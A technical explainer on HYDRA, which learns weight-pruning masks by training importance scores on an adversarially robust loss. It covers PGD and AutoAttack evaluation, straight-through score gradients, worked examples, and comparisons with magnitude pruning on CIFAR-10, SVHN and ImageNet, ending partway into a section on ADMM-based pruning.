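# Learned pruning masks trained on a robust loss

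## Robust training and weight pruning

Pruning a neural network means deleting some of its weights, the numbers it learns during training, so that it needs less memory and arithmetic. Adversarial robustness is a network's resistance to inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. Engineers sometimes need both, as in a vision system that must fit on a small device and withstand tampered images. The two are hard to combine because a network that loses most of its weights tends to lose more robustness than accuracy on unaltered inputs.

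A pruned network's performance depends heavily on which weights are deleted. For years the usual rule was to delete the smallest ones. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed learning which weights to delete instead. Their method gives every weight a trainable importance score, adjusts the scores to reduce the network's errors under attack while the weights stay frozen, and keeps the weights with the highest scores. The result is a pruning mask, a list with a one for each kept weight and a zero for each deleted weight. Most experiments in this field use image classifiers, and the most common dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color pictures in ten classes.

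### Adversarial examples and the PGD attack

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a network to misclassify it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed this weakness to the way small changes add up in a weighted sum. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and an attacker can change each input by at most $\epsilon$. To increase the sum as much as possible, the attacker raises each input by $\epsilon$ where its weight is positive and lowers it by $\epsilon$ where its weight is negative. The sum then rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight, so the total shift grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each one stays the same. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so thousands of changes too small to notice can add up to a large change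 in the sum.

Researchers state the strength of an attack as a limit on the change to each color value in an image. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range. In symbols, the limit is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255$, where $\delta$ is the change to the whole image and the norm is the size of its largest entry. This is the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and papers often shorten it to "$\epsilon = 8$".

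The standard way to search for a harmful change within the limit is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their defense around it. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and the gradient gives the direction in which each pixel value would have to move to raise it.
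3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed past the limit (the "projection").
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

One round of steps 2 to 4 is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $y$ for the correct label, $L$ for the loss and $\Pi$ for the projection.

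PGD can miss the worst possible change because the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it found were far apart but had very similar heights, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

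### Training against attacks

Adversarial training feeds the network attacked images in place of clean ones. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change $\delta$ to image $x$ that increases the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the images that PGD returns. A seven-step attack adds seven gradient computations to every update, so the method takes a lot of compute. The quantity inside the brackets is a robust loss. PGD gives only a lower bound on it, while certified training uses a provable upper bound.

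Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 against a seven-step attack that changed each pixel value by up to two levels per step and eight in total. The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under a stated attack, was 45.8% against 20-step PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so robust training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points even before any pruning.

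Robust training also needs more network capacity, which pruning reduces. A robust classifier has to keep each training image and the whole box of permitted changes around it on the correct side of a boundary, which makes the boundary more intricate than an ordinary classifier's. In these experiments, small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted one class for every image, although the same networks learned well from clean images.

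### Why tests now use AutoAttack

A defense can look strong because it was tested with a weak attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two faults in ordinary PGD. Its fixed step size suits only some networks. When a network is very confident, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and the attack stops moving, even though a harmful change may be close by. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant, which does not change its decisions, could restore the gradient and lower the measured robustness.

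Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the outputs. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, and the fourth is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. One CIFAR-10 defense fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.9%, while the network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points.

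The corrections are smaller for pruning, but they matter. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) surveyed 26 methods that try to preserve robustness while pruning, and found that only nine had been tested with AutoAttack. When they retested the available methods, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.7 to 6.4 points lower than the PGD figures in the original papers. Competing pruning methods often differ by no more than that, so a ranking based on PGD alone may be unreliable. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the de facto standard, but criticizes the habit of testing at a single perturbation limit.

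### The three-step pipeline

Modern pruning largely follows a method from *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Tran and colleagues, 2015). The method trains the full, or dense, network, deletes the weights whose absolute values fall below a threshold, and then fine-tunes the network by training the remaining weights further to make up for the deleted ones. Fine-tuning starts from the remaining weights' trained values because reinitializing them gave worse results.

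Pruning shrank AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy, and VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million. Much of this reduction depended on fine-tuning. Han and colleagues could remove about half of AlexNet's connections without fine-tuning before accuracy fell, and about eight in nine with repeated rounds of pruning and fine-tuning. Some layers could also be pruned more than others. AlexNet's first layer kept 84% of its weights, while its two largest layers kept only 9%.

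The second step multiplies the weights $\theta$ by a mask $m$, entry by entry, written $\theta \odot m$. With weights (0.8, −0.05, 0.3, −0.6) and mask (1, 0, 0, 1), the pruned network has weights (0.8, 0, 0, −0.6). Sparsity is the share of weights deleted, which is 50% here. At 99% sparsity, one weight in a hundred remains. A mask that can delete any individual weight produces unstructured sparsity, whereas structured pruning removes whole filters or channels.

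Unstructured sparsity saves storage directly, and Han and colleagues needed only 15.6% extra space to record the positions of the remaining weights. Unstructured sparsity saves time only with suitable hardware and software. *HASTE* (2026) attributes the inefficiency of unstructured sparsity on modern graphics processors to irregular memory access, but *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) reports a speed-up of about four times for a language model at 90% sparsity on an ordinary processor with a specialized engine.

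### Magnitude pruning and its assumption

Han's second step uses magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. It assumes that small weights matter least, which is plausible because deleting a weight changes the unit's sum by the weight times its input. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, ranks this rule among the simplest and most effective. Magnitude pruning doesn't use training images or a loss.

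The first robust pruning methods replaced ordinary training with adversarial training in the first and third steps but still pruned weights by magnitude. Piras and colleagues tested this approach on ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier, with CIFAR-10 and AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 39.7% at 90% sparsity, 37.6% at 95% and 30.0% at 99%. Other methods in the same benchmark started from dense ResNet-18 networks that scored between 43.5% and 49.5%. Magnitude pruning thus preserves much of the robustness at 90% sparsity but loses much more at 99%.

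A linear classifier shows how size can be a misleading guide to which weights to prune. Its margin is the distance by which the weighted sum falls on the correct side of the boundary. Goodfellow and colleagues derived that the worst attack on such a classifier lowers the margin by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Each weight therefore contributes to the margin through its input, and the attack subtracts $\epsilon$ times the weight's absolute value. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 8/255, or about 0.031. A weight of 2 on an input of 0.03 adds 0.06 to the margin of a clean image, but the attack subtracts 0.063, so the weight slightly lowers the margin overall. A weight of 0.5 on an input of 0.1 adds 0.05 and the attack removes only 0.016, yet magnitude pruning would delete this weight first. Deep networks are not linear, so the example doesn't show how often such cases arise in them,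 but it does explain why a pruning rule that ignores the attack could remove the wrong weights.

### What sparsity costs a robust network

Sehwag and colleagues measured how having few weights affects accuracy and robustness in VGG4, a small network with about 460,000 weights in seven layers. They trained a separate network from scratch at each sparsity, with ordinary training in one series and adversarial training in the others. At 75% sparsity, the networks with ordinary training kept 0.92 of the dense network's accuracy, while those with adversarial training at 8/255 kept only 0.74 of the dense network's robust accuracy. Weakening the attack to 2/255 raised this fraction only to 0.79. Larger networks lost robustness more slowly as sparsity grew, though still faster than they lost ordinary accuracy.

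These networks were sparse from the outset, so the experiment separates the effect of having few weights from the effect of choosing which trained weights to keep. It still gives a reason to study that choice, because if each remaining weight matters more under attack, a poor choice should do more harm.

### The problem of choosing a mask

Suppose a trained network has $N$ weights and the budget allows $k$ of them. The ideal mask solves

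$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^N,\ \|m\|_0 \le k}\ \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta \odot m,\ x_i + \delta_i,\ y_i),$$

where $\|m\|_0$ counts the ones in the mask and the sum runs over the training images. This is the adversarial training problem again, with the weights held still and the mask as the thing to find.

There are too many possible masks to try them all. There are 15,504 ways to keep 5 weights out of 20, and about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ ways to keep 25 out of 100. For VGG4 at 75% sparsity, the number of possible masks has roughly 112,000 digits. Each mask would also need its own attack on every training image, because deleting weights changes which perturbations are harmful. Evaluating weights one at a time is unreliable because two weights may be redundant, so that deleting both raises the loss a lot even though deleting either one alone barely changes it.

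Gradient descent, which trains the weights, cannot train the mask directly because it works by small adjustments and each mask entry has only two possible values. The methods in the survey by Piras and colleagues get around this in several ways. Some penalize large weights during training so that later pruning does less damage, and some solve a relaxed version of the problem before pruning by magnitude. The most common approach ranks the weights by a measure of their importance to robustness. In HYDRA and similar methods, that measure is a continuous score that gradient descent can adjust.

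## How HYDRA learns a pruning mask from the attacked loss

HYDRA took its trainable scores from *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, in which Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave image classifiers random weights, never changed them, and searched only for a good set of weights to keep. An earlier method for the same task gave each weight a probability of staying in the network, drew a new random mask from those probabilities at every step, and reached 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that the random draws limited this method's accuracy, because a large network would almost never use the same mask twice and its gradient estimates would be unstable.

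Their own algorithm, edge-popup, replaces the random draws with trainable scores and keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer. With 30% of its random weights, a Wide ResNet-50 reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. A ResNet-34 with about as many weights, all of them trained, reached the same accuracy. The random weights within each layer here had the same absolute value and differed only in sign. Magnitude pruning could not have ranked them, so the mask's quality came from the loss.

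### From random weights to robust ones

Sehwag and colleagues kept the scores and the rule for updating them, and changed most of what surrounded them.

| | Edge-popup | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|
| Weights under the mask | Random | Already trained against attacks |
| Loss that trains the scores | Ordinary | Robust |
| Starting scores | Random | In proportion to the trained weights |
| Share of weights deleted | Best results at 30–70% | 90–99% |
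| After the search | No further training | Fine-tuning |

Ramanujan and colleagues argued that edge-popup works best at middling sparsity because a layer has the most possible masks when half of its weights stay. A layer of 100 weights has about $10^{29}$ masks that keep 50 of them, but only 100 that keep one. HYDRA keeps a much smaller share of the weights than edge-popup, so it has far fewer masks to choose from, but its weights already hold what the network learned in robust training.

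A NeurIPS reviewer summarized the HYDRA paper by Sehwag and colleagues as edge-popup with a robust loss and a fine-tuning step, and called the contribution incremental but the results convincing. The summary describes the method fairly, since HYDRA's search differs from edge-popup only in its loss, its starting scores, and the weights it prunes.

### The algorithm step by step

The pipeline has five steps, given here with the settings for CIFAR-10.

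1. Train the dense network on a robust loss for 100 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training images. The attack is PGD with ten steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, and the training set includes 500,000 extra images with automatically assigned labels.
2. Freeze the weights and give each one a starting score in proportion to its trained value.
3. Train the scores for 20 epochs on the robust loss.
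4. In each layer, keep the weights whose scores have the largest absolute values, and fix this mask.
5. Fine-tune the kept weights for 100 epochs on the robust loss, starting from their values after step 1 and using a tenth of the earlier learning rate.

Step 3 approaches the problem of choosing a mask indirectly. Let $M(s)$ be the mask with ones for the $k$ weights whose scores $s$ have the largest absolute values. Training then looks for

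$$\min_{s}\ \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta \odot M(s),\ x_i + \delta_i,\ y_i).$$

*S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially this form for HYDRA and the methods that followed it. Any set of scores yields a mask of the right size, so gradient descent can change the scores freely. Every possible mask also has scores that produce it, so optimizing over scores doesn't rule out any masks.

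For each batch of images, step 3 ranks the scores, builds the mask, runs PGD against the masked network, computes the loss on the attacked images, and adjusts every score slightly. HYDRA uses its final sparsity from the first batch. At 99% sparsity, each prediction during the search uses only one weight in a hundred, although every weight has a score.

The initial scores are proportional to the weights, so they rank the weights by size and produce the same mask as magnitude pruning. Running step 3 for zero epochs would turn HYDRA into magnitude pruning with fine-tuning. Sehwag and colleagues tried one to 100 epochs and found that five already brought large gains in robust accuracy, with smaller returns after that. Their usual 20 epochs add 10% to the 200 that pretraining and fine-tuning take. Scores trained on only a few images improved little on the starting mask, and the benefit grew markedly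 only from about 5,000 images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set.

HYDRA deletes the same share of weights in every layer. Sehwag and colleagues imposed this rule to stop the algorithm from deleting mostly from the fully connected layers, which hold most of the weights in some of their networks. The algorithm therefore compares each weight only with others in its own layer, and it cannot keep more weights in a sensitive layer by deleting more from another. A later method, HARP, learns how many weights to keep in each layer, as well as which ones (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024, *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*).

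### The gradient of a score

Gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes when a score changes. Write $u_j = \theta_j m_j$ for the value of weight $j$ that the network actually uses, which is $\theta_j$ if the weight stays and zero if it goes. Write $a_j = |s_j|$ for the size of its score. The score affects the mask entry, the mask entry affects the value in use, and that value affects the loss, so the chain rule gives

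$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_j}\cdot\frac{\partial u_j}{\partial m_j}\cdot\frac{\partial m_j}{\partial a_j} = g_j\,\theta_j\,\frac{\partial m_j}{\partial a_j},$$

where $g_j$ is the loss gradient at the masked weight. Backpropagation, the usual procedure for computing gradients through a network, supplies $g_j$, and the frozen weight supplies $\theta_j$.

The last factor is the derivative of a mask entry with respect to its score. The entry is a step function of the score, staying at zero until the score enters the top $k$ and then jumping to one. Its true derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so training with this derivative would never change the scores.

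Edge-popup and HYDRA replace this factor with 1, which is called the straight-through estimator. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) discusses it as one of four ways to train units that output zero or one at random. The estimator copies the gradient at such a unit's output back to its input as if the step were not there. Bengio and colleagues credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and call the estimator biased, meaning its average differs from the true gradient.

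The name has since acquired two meanings. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reserves it for an estimator derived from a probability model of random units, and describes the use of a constant derivative as crude. HYDRA uses a constant derivative of 1, chosen for convenience rather than derived, and its mask involves no randomness.

With that substitution, one step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ changes the size of a score to

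$$a_j \leftarrow a_j - \eta\,\theta_j g_j.$$

The quantity $-\theta_j g_j$ estimates how much the presence of weight $j$ lowers the loss on the attacked images. Pruning the weight moves its value from $\theta_j$ to zero, which changes the loss by about $-\theta_j g_j$. Restoring a pruned weight changes the loss by about $+\theta_j g_j$. These are first-order estimates, which assume that the slope of the loss stays constant as the weight changes.

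The weights stay frozen, so the estimates add up over the batches. After $T$ steps of plain gradient descent at a constant rate, and provided that the score never crosses zero,

$$a_j^{(T)} = a_j^{(0)} - \eta\,\theta_j \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_j^{(t)}.$$

A weight's final score is therefore its starting score plus a running total of its estimated benefit under attack. A weight rises in the ranking when it consistently helps across batches. If it helps on some batches and hurts on others, the contributions largely cancel.

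The size of a weight still matters after the search begins, because each update contains $\theta_j$ as a factor. A weight close to zero starts with a low score, and its updates are too small to raise it much. Sehwag and colleagues found a matching pattern when they plotted which weights survived 20 epochs of adversarial score training. HYDRA deleted the weights nearest zero, as magnitude pruning does, but kept many fairly small weights that magnitude pruning would have deleted.

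For a linear classifier, the update measures exactly what a weight contributes to the margin under attack. On an input whose correct label is positive, the worst attack leaves a margin of $\sum_j(\theta_j x_j - \epsilon|\theta_j|)$, and $-\theta_j g_j$ is proportional to the $j$th term. In the earlier example, the attack makes the term for the weight of 2 slightly negative, so that weight's score falls, while the term for the weight of 0.5 stays positive and its score rises. With a loss on clean images, both terms would be positive and the larger weight's score would rise faster because its term is greater.

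### Why a deleted weight can return

A deleted weight contributes nothing to the network's output, so it may seem odd that its score receives a gradient. The reason lies in how the loss depends on a single connection. Suppose a weight links unit $u$ to unit $v$, with $Z_u$ the output of $u$ and $I_v$ the weighted sum that enters $v$. Then

$$g_j = \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,Z_u.$$

Both factors can be computed even when the connection is not in use, because unit $u$ still produces an output, unit $v$ still receives input from elsewhere, and backpropagation still computes how the loss would change if $v$'s input increased slightly. Ramanujan and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain the name edge-popup. If $\theta_j Z_u$ would push $v$'s input in the direction that lowers the loss, the score rises, and after enough such updates the connection pops back up into the network. A convolutional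 layer applies the same weight at many positions in an image, so the gradient is the sum over those positions.

If the weights were trained through the mask, a deleted weight would receive no gradient, because the gradient with respect to the weight is $m_j g_j$ and the mask entry $m_j$ is zero. The gradient with respect to the score is $\theta_j g_j$, which can be nonzero for a deleted weight because the frozen weight keeps its trained value. HYDRA can therefore restore a deleted weight at any time during step 3. In step 5 the mask is fixed, so deleted weights stay out.

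Some weights can still get stuck. If $u$ outputs zero for every image in a batch, its outgoing weights receive no gradient. If the mask has removed all of $v$'s outgoing weights, $v$ can't affect the loss, so its incoming weights receive no gradient either. Losing all outgoing weights becomes more likely at extreme sparsity. The VGG16 network in the HYDRA experiments has a layer that connects 256 units to 256 others, and at 99% sparsity each sending unit keeps fewer than three outgoing weights on average. If a unit loses all of them, the scores of its incoming weights can't change until at least one outgoing weight is restored.

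### Signs and absolute values

The published formulas differ in how they treat the signs of the scores. Ramanujan and colleagues define scores as positive and say in a footnote that they ensure this by taking absolute values. Their printed code does so just before ranking the scores, so the stored scores can be negative. HYDRA's software adapts the same masked layer, and its printed algorithm also ranks by absolute value. The absolute value matters in HYDRA because the starting scores have the same signs as the weights, and about half of them may be negative.

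Taking the absolute value adds one factor to the gradient, the sign of the score:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = \mathrm{sgn}(s_j)\,\theta_j g_j.$$

At the start, the score and the weight have the same sign, so this equals $|\theta_j|\,g_j$. A positive gradient lowers the score, which reduces its absolute value if the score is positive and increases it if the score is negative. In both cases the absolute value changes by $-\eta\,\theta_j g_j$, as in the update above.

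Zhao and Wressnegger define the mask as the scores that exceed a threshold, and the *S2AP* paper defines it as the top $k$ scores. Neither formula has absolute value signs. Taken literally, both would put every negative weight at the bottom of the ranking, and at 90% sparsity the first mask in a typical layer would keep only positive weights. But Zhao and Wressnegger say their starting ranking follows weight magnitudes, which requires ignoring signs, so the formulas are most likely shorthand. Anyone implementing HYDRA from its own paper could also misread the threshold. For a pruning ratio of 99%, the algorithm sets it at the first percentile, which keeps 1% of the weights only if percentiles are counted from the top.

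Because HYDRA ranks weights by the absolute value of their scores, an update meant to shrink a score near zero can move the weight up the ranking. For example, if a score has size 0.1 and a negative estimated benefit should lower it by 0.3, the stored score crosses zero and ends with size 0.2. If the next gradients also indicate a negative benefit, they push the size back down. At 99% sparsity the threshold usually lies well above zero, so these reversals should seldom affect which weights stay.

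### One update on four weights

A layer with four weights, of which the mask keeps two, can show how HYDRA swaps one weight for another. The trained weights are 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.1. Dividing their absolute values by the largest gives the starting sizes of the scores, 1, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, omitting a constant that HYDRA applies to the whole layer. The first mask keeps 0.8 and −0.5, as magnitude pruning would. PGD then attacks this two-weight network, and backpropagation gives the gradients in the table. The learning rate is 0.5.

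| Weight $\theta_j$ | Starting size | Gradient $g_j$ | $\theta_j g_j$ | New size | Kept before | Kept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.96 | Yes | Yes |
| −0.5 | 0.625 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | Yes | No |
| 0.3 | 0.375 | −1 | −0.3 | 0.525 | No | Yes |
| −0.1 | 0.125 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.15 | No | No |

The weights −0.5 and 0.3 both have a gradient of −1, but the first is deleted and the second is restored. The negative gradient means that raising the value at either connection would lower the attacked loss. Deleting −0.5 raises the value there to zero, and restoring 0.3 raises the value there from zero, so both changes should help. The estimated fall in the loss is 0.5 from the deletion and 0.3 from the restoration, or 0.8 in total. Magnitude pruning would keep −0.5 regardless of the gradients.

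The estimates also slightly lower the score of the weight 0.8, but its score is still much higher. If the gradients never changed, the score of the weight −0.1 would overtake it at the fourteenth update. In practice the gradients would change immediately, because the new mask changes the network's outputs and the weaknesses PGD can exploit.

Ramanujan and colleagues proved that this behavior is general, under some conditions. Suppose weight $i$ replaces weight $j$ after an update. Weight $i$ had the lower score before and has the higher one now, so its score must have gained more, or lost less, in that update. According to the update rule, this means that $\theta_i g_i < \theta_j g_j$. To first order, the swap changes the loss by

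$$\Delta L \approx \theta_i g_i - \theta_j g_j < 0,$$

so the loss on that batch goes down. The same argument covers several swaps at once within a layer.

The proof assumes plain gradient descent without momentum, a common technique that carries part of earlier updates into the next one. With momentum, gradients from earlier batches can cause a swap that the current batch's gradient would not. Ramanujan and colleagues used momentum in their experiments. The result also applies only to a single batch, which in HYDRA consists of attacked images that PGD made for the old mask. A new attack on the new mask may produce a perturbation that cancels the gain.

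### What the estimate leaves out

The first-order estimate treats the loss as a flat slope, but deleting a weight is a jump. A more accurate expansion is

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_j g_j\,\Delta u_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,l} H_{jl}\,\Delta u_j\,\Delta u_l,$$

where $\Delta u_j$ is the change in the value in use and $H_{jl}$ measures how the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves. HYDRA's scores use only the first sum. The terms with $j = l$ describe how the slope changes along a weight's own jump, and the terms with $j \neq l$ describe interactions between weights.

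Jumps can make the score misleading even with only one weight. Let the loss be $(u - 0.3)^2$ and let the deleted weight be 1. At $u = 0$ the gradient is −0.6, so the estimated effect of restoring the weight is to lower the loss by 0.6. The loss actually rises from 0.09 to 0.49, because the jump goes far past the best value of 0.3. Once the weight is back, the gradient is 1.4 and its score begins to fall. This can correct the mistake, but the search may later restore the weight again and keep switching it in and out.

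Interactions matter most when weights can substitute for one another. Suppose two deleted weights both have the value 1 and the loss is $(u_1 + u_2 - 1)^2$. The loss is 1 while both are out, and restoring just one would bring it to zero. Each weight has a gradient of −2, so both scores rise by the same amount and the weights may both be restored at once. The estimated decrease in loss is then 4, but the loss is still 1. Within a single update, the rule cannot account for the fact that either weight alone would have been enough.

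Repeated updates reduce both problems. HYDRA recomputes every gradient after each change of mask, so a weight's next estimate reflects which other weights are now in the network. A single ranking of the dense network's weights, even one based on the same product $\theta_j g_j$, would lack this feedback. The search can still stall. *Multicoated Supermasks Enhance Hidden Networks*, a 2022 paper on stacking several masks over the same random weights, found that a single edge-popup mask stops improving while its gradients are still nonzero. Conversely, small changes in the scores can swap many weights at once, as Piras and colleagues point out in *S2AP*.

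The scores also don't account for fine-tuning. Step 3 looks for the mask with the lowest attacked loss while the weights are frozen, but step 5 then changes the weights, so a mask that does better before fine-tuning may not do better afterward. When Ramanujan's group trained the weights inside a ResNet-50 subnetwork found by edge-popup, it reached 73.6% accuracy on ImageNet, while a randomly chosen subnetwork of the same size reached 73.5% after the same training. This result may not carry over to HYDRA, which fine-tunes weights that are already robust.

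## HYDRA compared with magnitude pruning under attack

To compare HYDRA with magnitude pruning, Sehwag and colleagues changed only the mask. They trained one dense network against PGD attacks, pruned one copy by weight magnitude and another by learned scores, and fine-tuned each for 100 epochs on attacked images. In each layer, both masks kept the same fraction of weights, so apart from random variation between training runs, any difference in the results should come from which weights each mask kept within a layer.

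The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and two networks: VGG16, with 15.3 million weights, and WRN-28-4, a wide residual network with 6.1 million. At 99% sparsity, VGG16 keeps about 153,000 weights and WRN-28-4 keeps about 61,000. The attack was PGD with 50 steps, 10 random restarts and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Network | Sparsity | Clean accuracy, magnitude | Clean accuracy, HYDRA | Robust accuracy, magnitude | Robust accuracy, HYDRA | Robust gain |
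|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 90% | 78.8 | 80.5 | 47.7 | 49.5 | 1.8 |
| VGG16 | 95% | 76.7 | 78.9 | 45.2 | 48.7 | 3.5 |
| VGG16 | 99% | 63.2 | 73.2 | 34.1 | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| WRN-28-4 | 90% | 82.8 | 83.7 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 1.4 |
| WRN-28-4 | 95% | 79.3 | 82.7 | 48.8 | 54.2 | 5.4 |
| WRN-28-4 | 99% | 66.6 | 75.6 | 36.1 | 47.3 | 11.2 |

HYDRA gave higher robust accuracy in every row, and its lead grew with sparsity. Clean accuracy rose too, so the extra robustness did not come at the expense of ordinary performance. (The paper prints a clean gain of 0.7 points for VGG16 at 90% sparsity, but its own figures give 1.7.)

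The lead grows largely because magnitude pruning does more damage at high sparsity. Let $R_D$, $R_M$ and $R_H$ be the robust accuracy of the dense network, the magnitude-pruned network and the HYDRA network. The share of the damage that HYDRA avoids is

$$\frac{R_H - R_M}{R_D - R_M}.$$

Magnitude pruning lowered the robust accuracy of VGG16 from 51.9% for the dense network by 4.2 points at 90% sparsity and 17.8 points at 99%. HYDRA avoided 43% of the drop in both cases. For WRN-28-4, which started at 57.2%, HYDRA avoided 41% of the drop at 90% sparsity, 64% at 95% and 53% at 99%. On CIFAR-10, a better choice of which weights to keep prevents roughly half of the drop from magnitude pruning, with no steady trend as sparsity rises.

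Even magnitude pruning did much better than training a sparse network from scratch. A VGG16 trained from scratch at 99% sparsity reached 24.6% robust accuracy, 9.5 points less than the magnitude-pruned network.

### Other datasets and the cost of the search

HYDRA also raised robust accuracy in all six comparisons on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The largest gain was 17.8 points, for VGG16 at 99% sparsity, where robust accuracy was 29.0% with magnitude pruning and 46.8% with HYDRA. Clean accuracy in this case was 50.4% with magnitude pruning and 84.3% with HYDRA, so the magnitude-pruned network misclassified about half of the images even when they were unaltered. Over the twelve comparisons on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the average gain in robust accuracy was about 5.6 points, or 4.5 without this case.

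HYDRA's benefit was smaller on ImageNet, where Sehwag and colleagues pruned a ResNet-50 and attacked it with perturbations of up to 4/255. At 95% sparsity, robust accuracy was 19.6% with magnitude pruning and 21.4% with HYDRA, and at 99% it was 9.8% and 13.0%. The dense network had 32.0%, so at both sparsities HYDRA prevented only about a seventh of the accuracy loss from magnitude pruning. Magnitude pruning in 20 smaller steps was still less robust than HYDRA, with 19.9% at 95% sparsity and 8.4% at 99%.

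The learned mask helped much less when pruning removed whole filters. With half of VGG16's filters removed, robust accuracy was 34.7% for magnitude pruning and 38.0% for HYDRA, both far below the dense network. With 90% removed, the two methods differed by only 0.3 points. Zhao and Wressnegger later found that pruning whole channels with HYDRA did significant damage, even when it only halved the arithmetic.

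The search is short on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but on ImageNet it took 90 epochs, as many as pretraining itself.

Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. The 2020 tables for adversarial training give one figure per setting with no measure of spread. When Zhao and Wressnegger repeated HYDRA on CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity, they reported robust accuracy with margins of about 0.5 to 1.5 points. A lead of 1.4 or 1.8 points at 90% sparsity is therefore weak evidence by itself, although HYDRA came out ahead in all twelve comparisons. The leads at 99% are too large for such variation to explain.

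### The comparison under AutoAttack

The comparison would be misleading if pruned networks resisted PGD better than dense ones but did not resist other attacks better. Sehwag and colleagues tested for this in VGG16. Raising the number of PGD restarts to 100 lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 points at 95% sparsity and by 0.7 in the dense network. AutoAttack lowered it from 48.7% to 44.8% in the pruned network and from 51.9% to 48.3% in the dense one. The drops are similar, so pruning did not make PGD noticeably less reliable.

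Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2023) independently got much the same result in *Samples on Thin Ice*, when they ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At 95% sparsity, HYDRA's robust accuracy fell from the reported 48.7% to 45.1% for VGG16 and from 54.2% to 50.9% for WRN-28-4. At 90% sparsity, the drops were 2.8 and 2.4 points. The sampling error with 1,000 images is about 1.6 points, so the new VGG16 figure agrees with the original AutoAttack result.

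Both checks confirm HYDRA's level of robustness, but neither included magnitude-pruned networks. The later benchmark by Piras and colleagues has AutoAttack results for both methods. At 99% sparsity, VGG16 scored 27.5% with magnitude pruning and 35.6% with HYDRA, and ResNet-18 scored 30.0% and 38.8%. HYDRA's leads of 8.0 and 8.8 points are close to the 7.6-point lead measured with PGD on VGG16 in 2020.

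At 90% sparsity, however, HYDRA leads by 8.3 points on VGG16 in the benchmark, compared with 1.8 points in the 2020 experiment. Differences in the dense networks or the training could explain the change. The benchmark reports 42.8% robustness for HYDRA's dense VGG16 but doesn't list the dense network used for the magnitude pruning results. The 2020 experiment is therefore the fairer comparison of masks, even though its attack was weaker.

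### ADMM-based pruning

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) is a stronger baseline than magnitude pruning. It splits a constrained problem into two simpler ones and solves them in turn. In robust pruning, one part trains the weights on attacked images and the other enforces the sparsity limit. The less useful weights shrink as the two alternate, and the method finally deletes the smallest.

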